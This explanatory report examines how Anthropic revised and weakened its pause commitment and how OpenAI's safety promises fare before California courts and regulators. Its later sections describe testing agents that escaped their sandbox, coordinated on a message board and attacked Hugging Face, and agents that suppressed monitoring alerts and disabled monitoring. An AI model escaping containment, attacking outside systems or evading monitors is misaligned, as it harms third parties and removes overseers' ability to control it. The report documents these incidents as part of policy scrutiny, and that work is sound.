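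Suppose tests showed that a model in training would soon be able to help make a biological weapon, but the ASL-3 safeguards needed another six months. Under the pause commitment, Anthropic would have to stop developing and deploying the model until the safeguards were ready. Every week of delay would lose it sales, so it had good reason to start on them early. Anthropic (2026) called this "an internal forcing function" when it announced the revision. It had also hoped that rivals would copy the policy, and that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade governments to act.

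The policy faced its first serious test in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that its newest model posed little risk of helping people make weapons. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These included classifiers, separate AI programs that block dangerous questions and answers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the 2026 revision, believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without the policy. But the safeguards were ready in time, so the company did not have to choose between pausing and breaking its commitment.

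### How the exception for rivals widened

Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's description of the old policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But the policy always contained an exception, which the second version made much wider.

| | Version 1 (September 2023) | Version 2 (October 2024) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
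|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause | Reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime, or pause | No commitment to pause |
| When rivals' conduct matters | In an "extreme emergency" | When a rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | From the start, for the strongest safeguards |

Version 1's example of an emergency was a "clearly bad actor" whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. A competitor clause in a footnote to version 2 covered ordinary business rivals. If another developer was about to release an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards. Anthropic said it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

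Under version 2, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. Under version 3.0, it begins with weaker safeguards and will adopt the strongest only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Two companies following version 3.0 could each wait for the other to adopt the strongest safeguards first, whereas two following version 2 could both have kept strong safeguards because neither would have given the other a reason to lower them.

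Anthropic added a commitment that could break the deadlock. If it has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards work better than its own, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at a similar cost. This helps less with expensive safeguards, where the pause mattered most.

### What else changed in version 3.0

Anthropic is still committed to ASL-3 protections, whatever its rivals do. It also remains committed to having an officer who oversees compliance, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside check on whether it has followed its main procedures.

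The 2026 revision moved the harder requirements into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. One is to protect model weights from theft by government hackers, which the old policy required at higher levels of capability. Another is for developers to make a strong argument that their models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" these recommendations, but does not promise to follow them if other developers do not.

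Anthropic replaced its pause commitment with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for the company's safety work, which it says are not "hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the company went ahead with them. They also cover models that only its staff use, if those add significant risk.

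Version 3.0 requires an independent review of a Risk Report only when two narrow conditions are both met. According to Williams and Freund, the model must be able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams in fields that affect international security, and the public version of the report must be significantly redacted. Anthropic judges whether each condition is met.

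The company has amended the policy four times since. In version 3.1, from April, Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and it describes that version as a clarification. Version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to protect its public mission, request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewer. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic lists version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as the current one.

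Version 3.2 is the most significant of these for outsiders, because managers no longer have sole control over whether a review happens. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the company's securities filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which limits its independence.

### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Anthropic gave three reasons. It had expected to know when a model crossed a threshold, but the tests were inconclusive. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such trials finish.

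The second reason was politics. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would help persuade governments to act, but it wrote that officials now prioritised competitiveness and growth. The third was the risk of acting alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet protect model weights against the most capable governments, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. If Anthropic stopped to wait for such protection, less careful developers might take the lead.

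Karnofsky also argued that the old policy created bad incentives. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed a high threshold, it could have been forced to pause, possibly for years. Staff who thought such a pause would be a mistake therefore had a reason to conclude that the model was still below the threshold. In his view, this distorted the company's risk assessments and planning. He also thinks that targets people can't reach are of little use to them, and that promises work best when they are ambitious but achievable, as the ASL-3 protections against misuse were.

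An episode just before the revision gives this argument some support. The old policy had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Outsiders have good reason to distrust a company's subjective judgments about a rule that could badly hurt its business.

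But Anthropic could have dealt with that problem by letting someone else make the judgment, just as the NRC decides whether a nuclear reactor may run. In response to similar suggestions, Karnofsky said that outside review was still experimental and that a company should not bind itself to reviewers who might not exist when it needed them. He has a stake in the outcome, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

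### Whether people had relied on the promise

Critics objected less to the reasoning than to what the company had let people believe. Oliver Habryka, a critic of AI developers who had argued with Anthropic's staff for years, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast. Other critics said people had chosen careers because of the promise. Karnofsky was surprised by how few specific examples they gave, and said he had always expected the policy to change a great deal. He also wished the original policy had not so strongly implied that Anthropic was committed to pausing unilaterally.

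Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasons for the change, but they agree with the critics that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct it. The company probably gained from that impression, because people who worried about AI could work for Anthropic or support it more comfortably if they thought it would stop at a known point.

Some critics go further and argue that a promise a company drops once it becomes hard to keep never provided any information. Bayes' rule supports most of this argument, because nothing forced Anthropic to pause from 2023 to 2026, so even a company that never meant to pause could have kept the commitment.

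The argument leaves out what the promise led Anthropic to do before it became too hard to keep. Anthropic spent money and staff time on the ASL-3 safeguards, and its classifiers sometimes blocked harmless requests from paying customers. An insincere company might have skipped that work, so it was some evidence of good faith. Revising the policy also took effort, as Karnofsky had been pressing for the change since February 2025. But the lost goodwill was small compared with the damage to the company from a pause that could have lasted years, so revision was the obvious way to avoid one.

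### A breach, a revision or a correction

Anthropic revised its pause commitment in February 2026 but did not breach it, by the definitions used for other companies' promises. The policy had allowed for amendments since its first version, and Anthropic announced the change, published the new text and gave its reasons. Nobody has shown that it had already trained or released a model that the old policy would have stopped.

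Anthropic has more than once loosened a rule shortly before it would have applied or just after failing to meet it. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted several lapses under version 1, including finishing a round of tests three days late. The new version extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to no longer require protecting model weights against all sophisticated insiders. It also removed the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, two weeks after saying how hard it had become to rule out that a model had crossed it.

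Each change had a plausible explanation. Rushed tests can be worse than late ones, and few companies can stop a determined insider. Together, however, the changes suggest that Anthropic treats its policy as a description of what it can reasonably do now. Such a document is respectable, but it isn't a promise that limits what the company may do later.

Version 3.0 corrected a false impression that Anthropic had helped create by calling its policy a public commitment. Anyone who read the footnote in version 2 already knew that the pause depended on rivals. The revision brought the company's statements closer to what it was likely to do, but departed from what it had said before.

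Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, but they became more positive after studying it. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind when it paused, or kept it and used the competitor clause, which would have tempted the company to claim that its own model added little danger. They thought dropping the promise openly was better than either option. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

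They also thought Anthropic could have offered more in exchange, such as a minimum budget or staff size for its safety goals. Such a promise would cost little, and outsiders could check it.

### Whether other companies followed

Before Anthropic dropped its pause, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework had all made the companies' safeguards depend on other developers.

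| Company | Date | How other developers' conduct matters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | It may lower safeguards if a rival reaches a threshold without equivalent ones |
| Meta | February 2025 | Its thresholds apply only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Whether it adopts the safeguards may depend on whether others do |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
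| Anthropic | February 2026 | It will adopt the strongest safeguards only if others do or if it has a clear lead |

OpenAI's clause was the strictest of the four. Before using it, the company had to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It also had to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind attached no comparable conditions. Meta's test did not mention competitors directly, but a Meta model would no longer count as unique if another company had already released an equally dangerous one.

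The other companies may have copied Anthropic's version 2, which came first, but there are other explanations. Meta and Google DeepMind published in the week before the Paris summit because they had promised in Seoul to have a framework ready by then. The idea of an exception was also older than any of these clauses. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, developed the idea of such policies with Karnofsky in 2023 and suggested from the start that companies include an exception in case others raced ahead.

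It is clearer that version 3.0 did not cause the other three clauses, since it came at least ten months after them. That version may still have made it easier for companies to weaken their promises further, as Williams and Freund feared in March. By June, the AI Safety Index's reviewers found that all four companies had weakened or dropped their pause pledges, but that finding does not show how much was due to Anthropic's influence and how much to the competition all four faced.

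Safety frameworks themselves spread more visibly. OpenAI published its first one three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind eight months after. Lawmakers also adopted the idea, most notably in the California law that binds developers to their published frameworks. Anthropic keeps a separate document to comply with such laws, so it can promise more in its voluntary policy than the law requires and change that policy more freely.

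### Checking the replacement promises

Anthropic has mostly done what version 3.0 said it would do, and some of it early.

| Promise | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A Risk Report every three to six months | Published on 24 February and 14 August |
| Start ambitious security research projects | Done by 2 April |
| Study how keeping data differently could improve safeguards | Done by 2 April |
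| By 1 January 2027, match or beat outsiders at finding ways round its safeguards | Done on 6 October |

The second Risk Report arrived ten days before the six-month limit. The last goal in the table was the most demanding. Anthropic pays outsiders who find "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and it wanted its own methods to find at least as much as all of them combined. It was only moderately confident of success when it set the goal. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system and compared the system's results with the outsiders' on its biological weapons classifiers.

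These results are weaker evidence than they look, because Anthropic chose the goals and decided when it had met them. Starting a research project is also much easier than finishing one. But a company that only wanted good publicity would not have needed to report as much bad news as Anthropic did in August.

In that 186-page report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from models that pursue goals of their own from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it also changed its earlier rating of the danger from known chemical and biological weapons and disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed. Anthropic had promised to maintain these safeguards whatever its rivals did, so the gap may have been an accidental breach. It raises doubts about the company's ability more than its honesty, since outsiders learned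 of it from Anthropic. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he had been sceptical of the reports but came to value them because this one disclosed a good deal that Anthropic did not have to reveal.

Anthropic also accepted an external review that its models in February did not require, with METR reviewing part of the first report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of the work. METR (2026) described in May the changes Anthropic planned to make to the report in response.

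METR then reviewed two parts of the August report. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the part on models with goals of their own, Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing. However, the reviewers saw only the company's internal report and called their work relatively lightweight. The other review was much more thorough and caused Anthropic more trouble.

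### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Under the current policy, Anthropic reaches an acceleration threshold when AI has plausibly made its models improve about twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research. Faster progress would leave the company and everyone else less time to find and fix dangers.

In version 3.1 Anthropic clarified that it meant twice the progress in what models can do, and not twice the productivity of its researchers. It said that this did not significantly change the policy, but the two readings are far apart. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power. If the computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms also takes computing power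 for experiments. In a simple model that gives experiments and researchers' work equal importance:

speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in researchers' work)

Researchers would therefore have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra estimates about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up. By the same formula, doubling researchers' productivity would make algorithms improve only 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic chose the reading that would trigger its obligations much later.

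In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

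METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold and that the public report understated the acceleration. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

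Anthropic told the public that it was below the line of 2, at 1.97, but told a reviewer that it might be above it. This discrepancy matters more than the small gap between the two numbers. Both statements may have been true, but people who read only the public one would have been more confident than the company was.

This also counts against part of Karnofsky's argument. He expected more honest assessments once a high reading no longer forced the company to pause. That requirement was gone by August, but the public report still leaned towards the reassuring answer. Anthropic may have had other motives, such as hiding its rate of progress from rivals. However, the public learned of the discrepancy because Anthropic gave METR the private report and let it publish its criticism.

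In a second study released the same day, METR concluded that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold.

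Outsiders cannot check that conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable and much like INPO's reason for keeping its evaluations of nuclear plants private. METR was at least able to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and roughly what they covered.

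### What Anthropic told investors

Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its S-1 that it had met the threshold. A company files an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in the filing, so the company has a stronger reason to be accurate there than in a blog post.

Zinner compared the three versions of the relevant passage. On 26 October Anthropic warned it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding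 the threshold.

A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research, which the policy also counts. Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expects. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page two days later, so someone who followed only those pages would have missed the news.

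In the filing, Anthropic was also more open about the limits of its caution. Dario Amodei had called on the industry to slow down in September. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic would slow down only together with the rest of the industry, and said that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its own research. Asking everyone to slow down while refusing to do so alone is consistent with version 3.0, but not with the 2023 promise.

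Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue goals from its Roadmap. It plans to record all its critical development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans more security research and systematic checks on whether its models behave as intended. The company says it is still "evaluating the implications" and will report further.

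The old policy would have required much more. Its highest threshold for AI research used almost the same measure of acceleration. As Karnofsky understood that policy, crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to protect its model weights against government hackers, and he saw no way to do that in time without a pause or something close to one. Anthropic therefore reached the situation in which its original promise would have been hardest to keep, less than nine months after withdrawing it. Anthropic might not have paused even under version 2, because it could have argued that a rival was about to cross the same line with weaker safeguards. But it would have had to make that argument publicly and acknowledge the danger.

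## OpenAI's safety promises before California's courts and regulators

OpenAI has had to defend its promises against a donor, negotiate new ones with two attorneys general and, since November 2026, answer a lawsuit by the state of California. Each dispute concerns a different kind of promise, and the law has treated each differently. No court has had to decide what Anthropic's pause commitment meant.

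### A founding promise and a late lawsuit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. Elon Musk helped found it, gave it tens of millions of dollars and left its board in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise money from investors.

In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI and its leaders for breach of charitable trust. An organisation that accepts money for a particular charitable purpose may have to use it for that purpose. Musk claimed he had donated on the understanding that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. OpenAI denied promising this and said that Musk had supported a for-profit structure in 2017 and wanted to control it.

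After a trial in Oakland, the court dismissed the case in May 2026 because Musk had sued too late. It did not decide whether OpenAI had made the promise or broken it.

Time limits on lawsuits spare defendants from answering for events after memories have faded. But they work badly when an organisation moves away from a promise in stages, because the limit usually runs from when the person suing knew, or should have known, about the breach. If a donor had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have replied that a nonprofit still controlled everything. A donor who waited until the for-profit arm was worth hundreds of billions of dollars risked being told that the suit should have been filed in 2019.

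California law gives the state's attorney general the main responsibility for supervising charitable assets and ten years to sue over their misuse. In 2025 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, used that power to bargain with OpenAI.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which has shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose. California Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object in return for promises listed in his office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, would hold about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion. The Foundation also appoints the company's directors.

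When those directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. OpenAI also agreed to keep reducing risks to teenagers and others, to report publicly each year on its mission and to make senior managers available to Bonta's office every quarter.

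The Delaware Department of Justice said in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that the state, where OpenAI is incorporated, had obtained similar terms. California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

A coalition of critics, Not For Private Gain (2026), checked the promises one by one in September. The table lists its findings on five of them.

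| Promise | What the public knew by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | The rule is in the company's charter, but the coalition rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" |
| The committee can delay or stop releases | Kolter testified that it had formally requested two delays |
| A contract gives the committee a right of approval | OpenAI has not published the contract |
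| Within a year, a second director serves only on the Foundation's board | OpenAI had not named one, with about a month left |
| The company reports each year on its mission | It had not published a report, but the first was not yet overdue |

Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial is the best evidence that the agreement preserved something real. He also said that nobody at the company had resisted the committee. The coalition's rating of "potentially noncompliant" is much weaker evidence. It is based on OpenAI's safety incidents, above all its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but directors who cared only about the mission could still have misjudged a risk. To prove a breach, Bonta would need records of the directors' discussions, and even those might not reveal their motives.

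The coalition, which called the restructuring a major loss for the public, makes a stronger point about staff. The committee consists of part-time board members, and the coalition found no public sign that anyone at the Foundation oversees the company full-time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so those directors were supervising themselves.

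Only Bonta's office and OpenAI are parties to the California agreement, and the San Francisco Superior Court decides any disputes between them over it. The agreement sets no fines, but neither side can end it without the other's written consent, which makes it much harder to revise than a safety framework. Its protection of the committee has a gap, however. It states that the committee will continue to have the power to stop releases, but requires OpenAI only to give Bonta advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority.

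Bonta also made his consent conditional on OpenAI having told him everything relevant, and he reserved all his rights. A coalition called EyesOnOpenAI wants him to use those rights. In a press release from the Economic Security Project, a member of the coalition urged him to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public. Undoing the restructuring would be harder after that, because many more investors would have bought shares on the assumption that it was settled.

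### How SB 53 makes a company's own rules binding

The agreement applies to one company, while the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied to the largest AI developers since January 2026. It covers models produced by very large training runs, those using more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

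These developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. It must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does if so, and how it uses outside assessors. A catastrophe is an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys property worth more than $1 billion. The law doesn't set a standard for any of the ten subjects. For example, a developer must describe its approach to outside assessment, but the law doesn't require a minimum amount.

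SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Employees who handle these risks can sue over retaliation for reporting a danger, but only the attorney general can seek penalties for the other violations.

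SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers cut it from $10 million and added the good-faith exception before passing the bill. Even the smallest developer subject to the main duties takes in about $1.4 million a day ($500 million / 365), which is more than one maximum penalty. If delaying a release by two weeks would cost a developer more than the fine, the fine alone cannot make its promise credible. A court could find many violations, as the New Mexico jury did in Facebook's case, but SB 53 does not specify how to count them.

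A developer can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. On its face, this allows a developer to weaken a safeguard, release a model it would have had to hold back under the old version, and tell the public up to 30 days later. A competitor clause makes such a release even easier, because a developer that uses the clause is following its framework.

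### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a breach came within weeks. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

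OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the rule in the safety report released with the model.

| | Preparedness Framework, as the Midas Project reads it | OpenAI's safety report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When the extra safeguards apply | When a model reaches high cybersecurity risk | When high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
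| Whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed them | Yes | No, because OpenAI judged that it lacked this autonomy |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to work independently for long periods. Under the first reading, a model needs the safeguards if it meets one condition. Under the second, it must meet two, so the safeguards apply to fewer models.

OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, because a model that cannot act alone for long has less opportunity for sabotage. But the company wrote the framework and had been using it since April 2025. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any doubt before the release.

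Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, it had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

The good-faith exception might not protect OpenAI if a court preferred the watchdog's reading, because it covers statements, such as OpenAI's claim to be "confident in our compliance", but not a failure to follow the framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and they could treat a safety framework the same way. If they instead accepted any reasonable reading, developers would have a reason to write unclear frameworks.

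Bonta's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law only requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and follow it.

### A second framework for the law

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as the framework that SB 53 requires. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

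Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's new framework a watered-down version of its Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a "critical" level of danger, and to work with outsiders on testing. Under the new framework, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. The Preparedness Framework also covers models that only OpenAI's staff use, whereas the new one mainly covers released models.

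Keeping two documents lets OpenAI aim higher in the voluntary one, as Anthropic does. But people who read the voluntary document may assume it is the one the state can enforce.

OpenAI had promised to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the critical level, because the framework did not yet say what safeguards such a model would need. In August, OpenAI judged that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical hacking abilities. It slowed some training and announced that it would write the missing rules. The coalition says OpenAI broke its promise by not updating the framework first, but SB 53's duty to comply applies to the other framework, not the Preparedness Framework.

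The Preparedness Framework is still partly subject to the law, because SB 53 bans developers from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, whichever document the statements appear in. OpenAI also cannot quietly shrink the binding framework, because it has to publish material changes and the reasons for them. But its own legal department oversees those changes, and nobody outside OpenAI has to approve them.

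### The Hugging Face attack and California's suit

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents for hacking skills when they escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had been sharing information on a message board, and about 700 joined the attack, which lasted two and a half days. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

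Bonta announced an investigation in August. At the end of September he demanded documents, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco, along with the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that was supposed to supervise the company under the agreement he had accepted a year earlier.

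The state argues that OpenAI's assurances about its tests were misleading. The table compares those assurances with the conduct alleged in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office.

| What OpenAI told the public, according to California | What California alleges |
|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources |
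| It monitored its models robustly | It did not follow its own policies, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later |
| Its sandboxes were strong enough to prevent real damage | The testing environment was flawed, and OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed protections while training and experimenting |

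The claim about monitoring looks strongest. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests three days later.

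The claim about removing protections is harder to judge. Testers often have to switch off a model's refusals to find out what it could do if misused. Doing so misleads people only if OpenAI implied that it kept the protections on, or that the sandbox made up for their absence.

### Unfair competition, public nuisance and SB 53

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. As under the federal test for deception, the state only has to show that the public was likely to be deceived. OpenAI could respond that its statements were too general to be false, or that they described other kinds of tests, so the exact wording will matter, as it did for Facebook.

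The second claim, public nuisance, does not depend on any promise and could succeed even if every statement OpenAI made was true. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a community's rights or safety, such as a factory fouling a town's air. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone whose computers are connected to the internet. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. But that paint was already in people's houses, whereas much of the harm from OpenAI's tests is possible future harm.

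The complaint's first page does not cite SB 53, and the civil penalties Bonta seeks come from the Unfair Competition Law. A breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a practice that violates another law as "unlawful", and SB 53 leaves other remedies intact.

The older laws fit these facts better. SB 53 defines most critical safety incidents by death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the Hugging Face attack was not known to have caused any of these. One definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour and requires that the deception materially raise the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's binding framework also contains little about models still in testing. It states that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models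 cannot freely connect to outside systems. The sentence appears in a section on protecting model weights, so OpenAI could argue that it was never a promise to protect others on the internet.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. The total would be $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, or $5 billion if it counted one misleading statement to each of a million Californians.

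Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. Similar failures at Anthropic, Meta and Google suggest that containing these models is difficult, but they do not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own tests.

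Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including, Boone reports, its October announcement that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude from this that they should disclose less. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. If the court orders OpenAI to hand over its records, outsiders may learn much more than they have from any voluntary report.

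### Florida, the nonprofits and private plaintiffs

Florida had sued first, on 1 June 2026. The state's attorney general accused OpenAI of suppressing internal warnings and deceiving users about the dangers of ChatGPT (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and product liability. Florida also named Altman personally as a defendant, which could change how executives weigh a promise, since shareholders mostly pay for a penalty on the company. By November at least eight states were suing over ChatGPT's effects on children and adults. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into the product and would keep improving it.

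On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, Claims Journal reported. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, citing company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Like Bonta, they rely on California's law against unfair business practices, but private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. Nonprofits that fear a future catastrophe may struggle to show this. The leaders' warnings also make it harder to argue that the companies hid the danger.

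### What each legal route can enforce

| Route | Who can sue | Time limit | What they must prove | How a company might avoid liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable trust | The attorney general, and sometimes a donor | Ten years for the attorney general | The company took money for one purpose and used it for another | Deny the promise, or change in small steps |
| 2025 agreement | The attorney general | Probably four years, as for other written contracts | OpenAI broke a particular term | Comply on paper with terms that are hard to check |
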